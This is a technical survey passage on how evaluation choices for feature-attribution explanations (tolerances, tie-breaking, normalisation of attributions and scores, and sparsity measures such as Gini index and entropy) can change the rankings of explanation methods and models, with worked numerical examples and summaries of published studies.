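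In an ImageNet example from Gevaert and colleagues, Grad-CAM beats DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, on most of the metrics they selected, but loses clearly on Minimal Subset Deletion. That metric's stopping rule may not be the reason, because Grad-CAM also loses on a metric that removes whole segments of the image.

An evaluator who sets a numerical tolerance must choose whether to make it absolute or relative to the full score. An absolute drop of 0.35 is modest if the full score is 0.99, but if the full score is 0.35, even an empty input qualifies. Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the full score avoids this. In a model with interactions, the score can also come within the tolerance and then leave it again as more features are restored, so the evaluator must choose between the first point at which it qualifies and the point after which it always does. Restoring features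 in batches also limits precision. With 224 pixels per step, two explanations that need 230 and 440 pixels are both recorded as needing 448.

### Monotonicity tests and ties

A pass-or-fail monotonicity test also has a tolerance, even if the evaluator leaves it at zero. The test restores features from least to most important and requires the score to rise each time. A and B both pass because every feature adds something. A stricter version could require each feature to add at least as much as the one before. A's features add 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so the third falls short by 0.2. B's add 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so the fourth falls short by 0.1. Both fail if the tolerance is below 0.1, only B passes if it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and both pass if it is above 0.2.

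For a single output, changing this tolerance can create or break a tie between two explanations but cannot reverse their ranking, because the one with the smaller shortfall passes whenever the other does. Over a dataset, however, it can reverse the ranking of methods by pass rate. Suppose one method has no shortfall on 60% of inputs and a large one on the rest, while another has a shortfall of 0.05 on every input. The first method has the higher pass rate at zero tolerance (60% to 0%), but the second has the higher rate at a tolerance of 0.1 (100% to 60%).

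Chan and colleagues avoid the tolerance by scoring monotonicity as a correlation between the tokens' importance and the model's probability as the tokens are added back. The score then depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order.

Removal tests also need a rule for features with equal attributions. Wickstrøm and colleagues define the removal order with "greater than or equal to", as do Wang and Wang, which leaves tied features in no particular order. Ties are common. As Gevaert and colleagues explain, LIME gives every pixel in an image segment the same attribution. If a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into 100 segments, about 500 pixels tie in each. If the test removes fewer pixels than that at each step, the sorting software determines whether they disappear row by row or in a scattered pattern, and scattered gaps can disrupt a network more.

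Suppose a third explanation in the four-feature example ranks features 1 and 4 joint first. After one removal, the drop is 0.4 if the evaluator removes feature 1 first and 0.1 if the evaluator removes feature 4 first. B's drop is 0.3, so the third explanation scores higher than B only in the first case. Averaging over both orders gives 0.25, which puts B ahead. Removing the tied features together avoids the arbitrary order, but the explanation then has no score for one removal, so the evaluator can compare it with B only after two removals.

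## Normalising attributions and scores

Researchers use "normalisation" for several operations that affect rankings in different ways. An evaluator can rescale the attributions before testing them, convert the model's output to another scale such as log-odds, or rescale the finished metric so that its worst and best possible values become 0 and 1. Readers who see only "normalised the scores" in a paper therefore can't tell which of its rankings the step could have changed.

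### Rescaling the attributions

The simplest normalisation that Wickstrøm and colleagues mention is subtracting the mean of the attributions and dividing by their standard deviation. This replaces every $\phi_i$ with $c\,\phi_i+b$, where $c$ is positive and both constants are the same for all features of the input. Dividing by the largest attribution has the same form, with $b=0$.

Multiplying all attributions by a positive constant or adding a constant $b$ to them doesn't change the order of the features, so deletion, insertion, AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores stay the same. Adding $b$ can still matter if the evaluator removes a percentage of the tokens with positive attributions, because it can change how many tokens are positive. It can also matter if the evaluator sums attributions over groups of different sizes, since a three-token word gains $3b$ and a one-token word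 gains only $b$.

Faithfulness correlation uses the numbers themselves, but Bhatt and colleagues compute it over subsets of one fixed size $n$. The attribution sum for a subset then becomes

$$\sum_{i\in S}(c\,\phi_i+b)=c\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i+nb$$

and Pearson correlation ignores both the multiplier and the constant $nb$. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on interactions between features in image classifiers, uses the average attribution of the subset instead of the sum. With a fixed size, this gives the same correlation.

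Standardising an attribution leaves its correlation unchanged if all subsets have the same size, but can change it otherwise. In the earlier model, four features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an attribution that gives exactly these numbers has a correlation of 1. After standardising, the correlation is still 1 with a fixed subset size, but falls to 0.41 if the evaluator uses every possible subset. This is because removing more features lowers the model's score more, while the sums of standardised attributions do not grow with subset size, since their mean is zero. An unstandardised attribution that swaps the two largest numbers has a correlation of 0.97 over every possible subset, higher than the standardised correct attribution. With a fixed subset size, its correlation is 0.8, lower than the correct attribution's.

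Infidelity does depend on the multiplier, as doubling attribution A showed in the example by Shanklin and colleagues. Dividing attribution A by its largest value raises its infidelity from 0 to 33.2. An attribution that gives every feature a value of 1 doesn't show which feature matters, yet it ranks higher because its infidelity is lower, at 31.5. The normalised values are all far smaller than the drops they are supposed to predict, so the attribution with the larger values gets the better score.

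Yeh and colleagues avoid this by scaling each explanation optimally before they compute its infidelity. If $\Delta=s(x)-s(x-I)$ is the observed drop, the best multiplier and the infidelity that remains are

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\phi^\top I)\,\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[(\phi^\top I)^2]},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\,(1-r^2),\qquad r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\phi^\top I)\,\Delta]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\phi^\top I)^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]}}$$

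Here $r$ is a correlation computed without subtracting the means. Attribution A scores 0 again whatever its original scale, and the attribution with equal values scores 19.3. Optimal scaling therefore makes methods with different units comparable, but infidelity then no longer tests whether an attribution predicts the size of a drop, and that test made it stricter than correlation. Optimal scaling also doesn't correct for a shift, so adding 5 to every value in attribution A leaves an infidelity of 4.4 after the best rescaling. If the multiplier can be negative, an attribution with every sign reversed also scores a perfect 0.

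Multiplying each attribution by its feature's value, as Gradient × Input does, can change how the features rank, because the multiplier varies between features. Yeh and colleagues call explanations without this step local and those with it global. They recommend comparing explanations within each type because the two types describe different things.

### Signed and absolute values

Taking absolute values can change every metric discussed so far. Subhash and colleagues point out that some attribution methods give both positive and negative numbers and others give only non-negative ones, so an evaluator comparing the two types has to decide how to handle the signs.

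Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant an approval score of 0.7. Income adds 0.2 to the score, a recent default subtracts 0.3, and a long account history adds 0.1. The table compares an attribution that lists these three contributions with a version that drops the minus sign. In the first two rows, only the highest-ranked feature is removed, and in the last two, each feature is removed separately.

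| Metric | Signed | Absolute | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.2 | −0.3 | Signed |
| Absolute change in score (higher is better) | 0.2 | 0.3 | Absolute |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 1 | −0.76 | Signed |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0 | 0.12 | Signed |

The second row follows the prediction gap on important features, a metric from Shanklin and colleagues' comparison. This metric perturbs the top features and records how much the score changes in either direction. Comprehensiveness counts only a fall in the score as evidence that the feature mattered, so it penalises an explanation that ranks the default first.

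The better version depends on what the applicant wants to know. Income is the main reason the score is as high as 0.7, while the default has the largest effect overall and is the reason the score isn't higher. A signed attribution contains both facts, but a metric that sorts by the signed numbers puts the default last.

Yeh and colleagues used a different kind of test on real images and found that the sign of the attributions had a large effect. They explained a ResNet-50's predictions, randomised the network's final layer, and explained the predictions again. An explanation that depends on the model should change, so a low rank correlation between the two explanations is better. "Square" is the attribution that minimises infidelity measured by removing square patches.

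| Method | Signed | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Square | 0.13 | 0.28 |

When attributions keep their signs, the smoothed gradient does best and all five methods pass. With absolute values, Square does best by a wide margin and the smoothed gradient ties for last. The smoothed gradient's lead of 0.03 with signs has no error bars and may be noise, so these results are weak evidence that the ranking truly reverses. They are much stronger evidence that keeping or dropping the sign can determine whether a method passes.

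### Logits, log-odds and probabilities

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities can reverse the ranking of two attributions. For a classifier with two classes, the logit $z$ is the log-odds of the predicted class, and the probability is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose two attributions are each scored over two removal steps. Under the first attribution, the logit is 5 after one step and −6 after two. Under the second, it is −0.2 after each step. The first attribution has the higher mean probability (about 0.50 against 0.45) but the lower mean logit (−0.5 against −0.2).

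| Output scale | First attribution | Second attribution | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits (lower is better) | −1 | −0.4 | First |
| Sum of probabilities (lower is better) | 0.996 | 0.900 | Second |
| Steps at which the class has changed (higher is better) | 1 | 2 | Second |

A small change in the logit changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. If the first attribution's logit had fallen only to −3, its probability at that step would have been 0.05 instead of 0.002, but its logits would have summed to 2 and it would have lost on every row. Its win on logits therefore depends on how far the logit falls once the probability is already close to zero.

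As with the choice of threshold, this kind of reversal requires curves that cross. But averaging over inputs can cause a reversal even with a single removal step. Suppose method X lowers the logit to 2 on one input and 0.5 on another, while method Y lowers it to 4 and −0.5. X has the lower average logit (1.25 against 1.75), but Y has the lower average probability (0.68 against 0.75). X's advantage on the first input, where the model stays confident, counts for more in logits, whereas Y's advantage on the second, where the model is unsure, counts for more in probabilities.

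With separate logits for each class, the ranking can change for one input and one step. Imagine a classifier with a logit for "cat" and another for "dog". One removal leaves them at 2 and −3, and a different removal leaves both at 3. The first removal gives the lower cat logit, but the cat probability is still 0.99, compared with 0.5 after the second. A class's raw logit can fall because all the logits fell together, which has no effect on the probabilities. The log-odds do not have this problem, because they compare the class with its competitors:

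$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}=z_c-\log\sum_{j\neq c}e^{z_j}$$

There is no settled convention for whether to compute faithfulness metrics from probabilities or logits. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) computes insertion and deletion from probabilities, while *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which explains image classifiers in terms of concepts, uses logits for its versions of the same tests. *H-Sets* uses logits for faithfulness correlation. Shanklin and colleagues allow either in their general definition of a model score, but for the credit model in their case study, they follow the bank researchers who proposed it and use log-odds.

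Log-odds are easier to justify than probabilities if the evaluator wants to compare the evidence that features provide, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale, whereas probabilities level off near 0 and 1. The reverse is true if people act on the probability itself.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports scores in both probability and log-odds for five attribution methods on 100 texts. LIME, KernelSHAP and the related method S1-SHAP, which all remove groups of words, consistently did better than removing one word at a time or ranking words at random. On one dataset, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on both scales, at 0.455 in probability and 2.772 in log-odds. The choice of scale did not change the main conclusion here, as expected when some methods are clearly better than others.

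*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) counts changed predictions instead. It removes 5% of the tokens at a time for 20 steps and records how often the predicted class flips. A higher count is better for deletion, whereas a lower deletion score is usually better. With two classes, the count ignores a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 but registers a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a flip.

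The paper suggests that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing each feature, should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion if the test measures changes in probability. It also suggests that counting flips may weaken this advantage. Even with probabilities, the argument is only safe for the first removal, because features can interact, as in the example by Shanklin and colleagues.

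### Comparing scores with an empty input

Some researchers rescale the metric itself, so that a score also reflects how high or low it could have been. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) did this for text by comparing each score with the model's output on an empty input. They were testing whether the passages people mark as evidence are faithful to the model.

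One of their datasets contains Wikipedia comments, some of which are personal attacks. If a comment isn't an attack, annotators usually mark nothing. This empty rationale gets nearly perfect sufficiency because the model also predicts "no attack" for an empty text. For one friendly comment, the score was 0.971 on a scale where 1 is best.

Carton and colleagues define the null difference as the drop from the full text to an empty one, $N=\max(0,\,s(x)-s(\varnothing))$. With negative drops set to zero, their normalised scores amount to

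$$\mathrm{NormComp}=\frac{\max\big(0,\,s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})\big)}{N},\qquad \mathrm{NormSuff}=1-\frac{\max\big(0,\,s(x)-s(x^{R})\big)}{N}$$

Both normalised scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 on the full text, 0.92 on the rationale alone and 0.90 on an empty text. The rationale loses only 0.03, but even the empty text loses only 0.05, so the rationale's normalised sufficiency is 0.4. If the probability is instead 0.80 on the rationale and 0.10 on the empty text, the rationale loses more, 0.15, but its normalised sufficiency rises to 0.82.

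Normalisation changed several comparisons between classes. With the language model RoBERTa, the sufficiency of the "no attack" rationales fell sharply. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, removing the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalisation removed most of that gap. Similar gaps remained on film reviews and a reading-comprehension dataset, so the model's default answer could not explain those gaps.

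For a single input, normalising in this way cannot reverse the ranking of two rationales, because $N$ is the same for both, although the limits at 0 and 1 can create ties. More generally, Shanklin and colleagues state that a positive rescaling and shift preserves the ranking as long as the constants do not depend on the explanation. This condition may not hold for the insertion score in *Visual-TCAV*, which subtracts the logit of the image with a concept removed. If removing different concepts leaves different starting images, the amount subtracted differs between concepts.

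Dividing by $N$ can reverse the ranking of two methods across a dataset, because it gives more weight to inputs where $N$ is small. Suppose $N$ is 0.9 for one text and 0.1 for another. Method P has drops of 0.60 and 0.02, and method Q has drops of 0.50 and 0.08. P has the higher average comprehensiveness, 0.31 against 0.29. After normalisation, Q has the higher average, 0.68 against 0.43.

Removing every feature also does not always produce the largest possible drop. In the lending example, the contributions of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 cancel out, so the applicant's score equals the score of an empty application. The null difference is therefore zero and the normalised scores are undefined, even though each feature affects the score. Removing only income and account history would lower the score by 0.3.

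Clipping can hide real differences too. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* examines clinical triage texts, where keeping only the top words gave a higher average probability than the full text for all three methods that remove groups of words. Clipping would set every such gain to zero, so small and large gains would be treated as equal. However, Carton and colleagues found similar overall patterns on their own data without clipping.

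Their normalised scores kept fluctuating during training even after the model's accuracy had settled, so two equally accurate versions of one model could get different scores. They conclude that researchers should be careful when comparing sufficiency or comprehensiveness across models.

### Normalising by the best and worst possible order

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, replace the empty input with the highest and lowest scores that any order of the features could achieve. They start with two linear models whose features are all equal to 1:

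$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1, and each model's exactly correct attribution is its list of weights. Removing features from most to least important lowers $f_1$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. It lowers $f_2$ by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. The correct explanation of $f_2$ gets a better comprehensiveness score because $f_2$ depends mostly on one feature. Even an explanation of $f_2$ that swaps its two most important features scores 0.775, which is higher than the score for the correct explanation of $f_1$.

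Edin and colleagues use "sufficiency" for the average drop when the least important features are removed first, so a lower score is better. The correct attributions score 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. These are the lowest averages any order can produce, just as the comprehensiveness scores are the highest.

Interactions between features change the limits as well. Edin and colleagues compare two further models, each with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two pairs of features. One model counts a pair if either feature is present (OR), and the other counts it only if both are present (AND).

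| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, linear with spread-out weights | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, linear with one dominant weight | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR pairs | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND pairs | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible explanation of the AND model scores higher on comprehensiveness than the best possible explanation of the OR model, so comparing raw scores between the two models gives no information about the explanations.

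If $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest possible values for a given model and input, the normalised score is

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-L}{U-L}$$

Edin and colleagues use this formula in their algorithm, but their printed equation subtracts $U$ in the numerator instead. This would make every score 1 too low but leave all rankings the same.

Explanations A and B in the threshold example were for a model with the same four contributions as $f_1$. Normalising changes their full-curve averages from 0.675 and 0.725 to 0.7 and 0.9, compared with 1 for the correct order. The faulty explanation of $f_2$ gets 0.77, so it no longer scores higher than the correct explanation of $f_1$.

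Dividing by the range also magnifies small differences when the range is narrow. If four features contribute 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the order hardly matters and the range is only 0.015. Putting one of the middle features ahead of the top one worsens the raw score by 0.0025 but the normalised score by 0.17. If all four contributions are equal, the range is zero and the normalised score is undefined.

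### Finding the limits

Edin and colleagues' exact method scores every possible order of removing the features. With $N$ features there are $N!$ orders, or about 479 million for 12 features, so they applied it only to short texts. Much of that work is avoidable, because the model's output depends on which features are missing and not on the order in which they were removed. For 12 features there are only 4,096 possible sets of missing features, and running the model once on each gives all the outputs needed to find the best and worst orders exactly.

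For longer texts they use a beam search, once for each limit:

1. Start with no features removed.
2. Extend each order in the current list by every feature that remains, and run the model on each result.
3. Add the new drop in the score to the order's running total.
4. Keep the $B$ orders with the highest totals, or the lowest totals for the lower limit.
5. Repeat until all the features are gone, then divide the best total by $N$.

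This takes on the order of $BN^2$ model runs, compared with $N$ for ordinary AOPC. With $B=5$ and 100 features, that is about 50,000 runs instead of 100. The 50,000 runs took around a minute for BERT on an A100 GPU, and texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each.

The beam size $B$ is a new setting that can affect the result. For example, a model might give 0.9 if either of two words is present and add 0.1 for a third word. With a beam of 1, the search removes the third word first, because removing either of the others alone changes nothing, and it finds an upper limit of 0.40. Removing the pair first gives the true upper limit, 0.63. The search finds the correct lower limit, 0.37. An explanation that ranks the pair first should get a normalised score of 1, but with these limits it gets 8.

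Edin and colleagues start with a beam size of 1 and double it until two doublings in a row change neither limit by more than a chosen threshold. A looser threshold can stop the search while the limits are still too close together. Even stable limits may not be the true ones, because the search may find a larger combination of words only with a larger beam.

On the short texts, a beam of 5 gave nearly the same rankings as the exact method, and it was enough for stable limits on four of the five long-text datasets. The fifth, AG-News, needed a beam of 1,000, even though its texts are shorter than many of the others. Edin and colleagues suspect that its models respond only when several words are removed together, but they did not test this.

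### How much the rankings changed

Edin and colleagues tested 12 language models trained on five datasets, replacing removed words with a mask token in most models. The limits varied widely. On short Yelp reviews, the average upper limit for comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

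The table shows Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after normalisation, so lower values mean more pairs changed order. "Models" refers to rankings of different models under the same attribution method, and "methods" refers to rankings of attribution methods on the same model.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
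|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation reordered models far more than it reordered attribution methods. On average across the ten comparisons, ignoring ties, about 15% of model pairs changed places, compared with 4% of method pairs. The largest change was for comprehensiveness on AG-News, where more than a third of the model pairs swapped (tau = 0.25).

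An exception to this pattern is sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where the models kept the same order but some of the methods changed places. For comprehensiveness on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the two correlations are almost equal. AG-News and SNLI have only three models each, so their model rankings depend on very few pairs.

Edin and colleagues' correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 show that normalisation altered some rankings of methods within a model, although they conclude that it did not. Normalisation can't change the ranking for a single text, because $L$ and $U$ are the same for every method. The changes can arise when an evaluator averages over texts, because normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range, as in the example with methods P and Q. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising unless an evaluator only wants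 to rank methods on one model. That exception is reasonable for methods with clearly different scores, but less safe for close ones.

Normalisation had a larger effect on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest this is because long texts contain many words the model ignores, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Adding 96 irrelevant features to $f_1$ and $f_2$ would raise the comprehensiveness of their correct attributions to 0.990 and 0.996. This would shrink the gap between the models from 0.15 to 0.006, leaving little for normalisation to correct.

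Large differences between models can remain after normalisation. On the long Yelp reviews, DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the layers of a transformer, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues think RoBERTa may fit the assumptions of current attribution methods less well. But the upper limit used for normalisation comes from the order of masking words that lowers the model's score fastest, and that order may work partly because masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model. A low normalised score could therefore also mean that the search for this order found disruptive combinations of masked words that a faithful explanation need not rank first.

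Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC scores across models, including Hase and colleagues' work on masked training. Their objection to such comparisons applies when a method's score on standard BERT is compared with its score on the BERT trained on masked text. It is much weaker against the swap between Anchors and LIME, because that result comes from comparing the two methods within each model.

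## Measuring sparsity

Sparsity, or how few features carry most of an explanation's weight, can conflict with faithfulness. For the earlier four-feature model, the correct attribution is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The attribution (1, 0, 0, 0) is sparser, but it gives no weight to three features that the model uses. Bhatt and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which an explanation is faithful but uses so many features that people struggle to understand it.

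Researchers report sparsity together with faithfulness because larger explanations tend to get better faithfulness scores. In the four-feature model, removing all the features gives the largest possible drop in the score, and keeping them all preserves the whole score. A rationale that names all four features therefore does as well as possible on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but doesn't help the reader tell which features matter most.

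### The common measures

Most sparsity measures ignore the signs of the attributions. Many start by dividing each attribution's size by the total, which gives the feature's share of the weight:

$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

The simplest measure counts the features whose share is above a cut-off $t$, so a lower count is sparser:

$$\mathrm{Count}(t)=\#\{i:\;p_i>t\}$$

A cut-off keeps the count from treating a tiny attribution the same as a large one. But *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) points out that the result then depends heavily on which cut-off is used.

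The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, needs no cut-off. With $n$ features and $p_{(k)}$ as the $k$-th smallest share, it is

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_{(k)}\,\frac{n-k+\tfrac12}{n}$$

It is 0 when all the shares are equal and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has all the weight, so higher values mean sparser explanations.

Bhatt and colleagues use entropy instead:

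$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ features have equal weight, so lower entropy means a sparser explanation. Subhash and colleagues note that entropy is easy to compute but may not match how people think of complexity.

Effective complexity, from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, is the number of top-ranked features needed to hold the prediction steady:

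$$k^*=\min\Big\{k:\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(s(x),\,s(x')\big)\big]<\varepsilon\Big\}$$

Here $x'$ keeps the $k$ top-ranked features of $x$ and gives the others random values, $\ell$ measures the error in the prediction, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. A lower value means a simpler explanation. Computing this measure requires running the model, so it partly tests faithfulness too. In this it resembles the earlier test that keeps features until the score is within a tolerance.

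For explanations that select part of a graph or image, sparsity is usually the share left out. If the rationale $R$ contains $|R|$ of the $n$ edges or pixels, then

$$\mathrm{Sparsity}=1-\frac{|R|}{n}$$

### How the measure can reverse the order

Consider two new attributions for the same four features, A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and B = (0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.01). Each sums to 1, so the values are already shares of the total.

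| Measure | A | B | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count above 0.05 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Count above 0.12 | 1 | 3 | A |
| Count above 0.15 | 1 | 3 | A |
| Count above 0.12, after dividing by the largest value | 4 | 3 | B |
| Gini index | 0.45 | 0.25 | A |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 1.14 | A |

Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.15 reverses the order because A's three small values fall below it. Changing only the normalisation can also reverse the order. At a cut-off of 0.12, dividing A by its largest value raises each 0.10 to 0.14, which is above the cut-off, while B still has three values above it. The two normalisations give opposite orders at any cut-off from 0.10 to just under 0.143.

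Both orders are reasonable, because A suits a reader who wants the main reason for a prediction and B suits someone who has to check every feature with a noticeable weight.

Effective complexity depends only on the order of the features, so if the evaluator breaks A's ties in B's order, A and B have the same effective complexity for any model and tolerance. Their deletion scores are also identical, so two attributions can differ greatly in sparsity and still score the same on a faithfulness test.

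The Gini index and entropy can also rank explanations differently. If A were (0.52, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16), it would still be sparser than B by the Gini index (0.27 versus 0.25, where higher is sparser). B would be sparser by entropy (1.14 versus 1.22, where lower is sparser), because one of its weights is closer to zero.

Standardising the attributions leaves the deletion score unchanged but can reverse their ranking by sparsity. Subtracting the mean turns A into (0.45, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15) and B into (0.09, 0.08, 0.07, −0.24). In absolute value, B's least important feature now has half the total weight, and B has the higher Gini index, 0.27 against 0.25.

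Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. They took four of the criteria from work on wealth inequality, and not all six clearly suit explanations. One requires that adding a zero increase sparsity. Adding four irrelevant features to B raises its Gini index from 0.25 to 0.625, higher than A's 0.45, but leaves its entropy at 1.14. The Gini index is better for readers who care what fraction of the input matters, and entropy is better for those who care how many features they have to consider.

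The features therefore need to be the same for every method. In *DocXEval*, a benchmark for models that read documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) point out that methods removing whole groups of features automatically get lower complexity scores than gradient methods, which score every element separately. The benchmark adds up all attributions over the same words and image patches before comparing them.

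### Published comparisons

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compared Saliency, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on one news excerpt. Each method gave non-zero attributions to 25 words, but their effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6 words, respectively. When the researchers kept only that many top-ranked words for each method and replaced the others at random, the model's prediction stayed the same between 75% and 77% of the time. Integrated Gradients had therefore found a much smaller group of words that preserved the prediction about as often, although a single excerpt can't show whether it usually does.

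Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) report a case in *VARSHAP* where which method looks sparser depends on the measure. Their method, also called VARSHAP, scores a feature by how much knowing its value reduces the variation in the model's output when the input changes slightly. They compared eight set-ups of VARSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on nine combinations of dataset and model. The table shows the average ranks of five of these set-ups, where lower is better. The number after VARSHAP sets the size of the input changes.

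| Method | Gini index | Entropy | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARSHAP, 1.0 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| VARSHAP, 0.6 | 2.22 | 1.89 | 3.00 |
| VARSHAP, 0.3 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 5.00 |
| KernelSHAP, data as reference | 4.11 | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| KernelSHAP, zero as reference | 5.00 | 4.89 | 3.22 |

VARSHAP with small changes (0.3) clearly beats both versions of KernelSHAP on the Gini index and entropy but loses to both on effective complexity. The ranking of the two KernelSHAP versions also depends on the measure. But a version of VARSHAP comes first on all three measures, so the choice of measure does not affect the main claim that VARSHAP gives concise explanations.

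Gajewski and colleagues give no error bars for these ranks. The swap for first place on entropy, 1.89 against 2.00, reflects a difference of one rank in one of the nine combinations. They set the tolerance for effective complexity at 0.05, and a different tolerance might have changed the order on that measure. They say they tuned the metrics' settings to get a suitable spread of scores, which took about 200 hours of processor time.

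The larger comparison by Saifullah and colleagues covered 13 attribution methods, four models and eight datasets. Rankings by count, Gini index and entropy correlated moderately (0.54 to 0.66). Effective complexity correlated very weakly with the Gini index and entropy, and not at all with the count. They consider this unsurprising because effective complexity is the only one of the four metrics that runs the model.

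Saifullah and colleagues count groups of features with a share above 0.001, and this cut-off could also affect their results. If an attribution spreads its weight evenly over 500 groups, each has a share of 0.002, so all of them count and the attribution gets the worst possible score. With 1,000 groups, no share exceeds the cut-off and it gets the best possible score. They mention that their inputs can have hundreds or thousands of features, so this could happen in practice.

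Their tolerance for effective complexity is 0.1, but they apply it to the square of the relative change in the model's output, so the output can change by about 32% before the test counts a feature as necessary.

Sparsity can also depend on the attribution method's settings. LIME was among the sparsest methods in the tests by Saifullah and colleagues, where it used a penalty that pushes small attributions to exactly zero. In the tests by Gajewski and colleagues, all three LIME set-ups came last on the Gini index and entropy. The two studies also used different data and models, so the penalty may not fully explain the difference in results.

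Researchers are still adding choices of this kind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures complexity as the entropy over a list of top-ranked features, and uses a different explanation method to set the list's length for each text. The maximum entropy for $k$ features is $\ln k$, so longer lists can have higher entropy, and changing the method that sets the length could change the complexity scores.

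### Fidelity and sparsity in graphs

The effect of explanation size on faithfulness scores is a particular concern for graph neural networks, which make predictions from nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An explanation is usually a set of edges. Researchers use "fidelity" to mean the drop in the model's score after removing those edges, which is the same calculation as comprehensiveness.

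Suppose the features that contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are edges in a graph. One explanation includes only the most important edge, and another includes the other three. The second has higher fidelity, 0.6 against 0.4, even though it is the worst possible choice of three edges.

*FlowX* (2022) argues that fair comparisons must therefore control sparsity. Researchers often do this with a fidelity–sparsity curve. They remove each method's top-ranked edges at several sparsity levels, plot the drop in score, and compare methods at the same level. In *GOAt* (2024), the paper's own method had the highest fidelity at every level tested, so the choice of level did not change which method ranked first.

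Explanation methods can't always be compared at equal sparsity. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) notes that two of the methods it tests, SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer, do not rank the edges, so it could only compare them on samples with similar sparsity. The paper defines sparsity in the usual way in words, but the fraction in its formula is upside down, so an explanation with 5 of 20 edges would have a sparsity of −3 instead of 0.75.

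Papers also differ in what they count. *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) counts nodes as well as edges, which can change which of two explanations is sparser. For example, a path of five edges touches six nodes, while four fully connected nodes have six edges between them. The path is sparser if only edges count (5 versus 6), but the four connected nodes are sparser if nodes count too (10 versus 11).

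| Explanation | Sparsity, edges only | Sparsity, nodes and edges |
|---|---|---|
| Path of five edges | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Four fully connected nodes | 0.70 | 0.67 |

*GISExplainer* (2024) explains predictions about single nodes and divides by the number of edges that can affect the node being explained. If only 8 of the 20 edges can affect it, the path's sparsity is 0.38 instead of 0.75. Curves from two papers at "75% sparsity" could therefore describe explanations of very different sizes.

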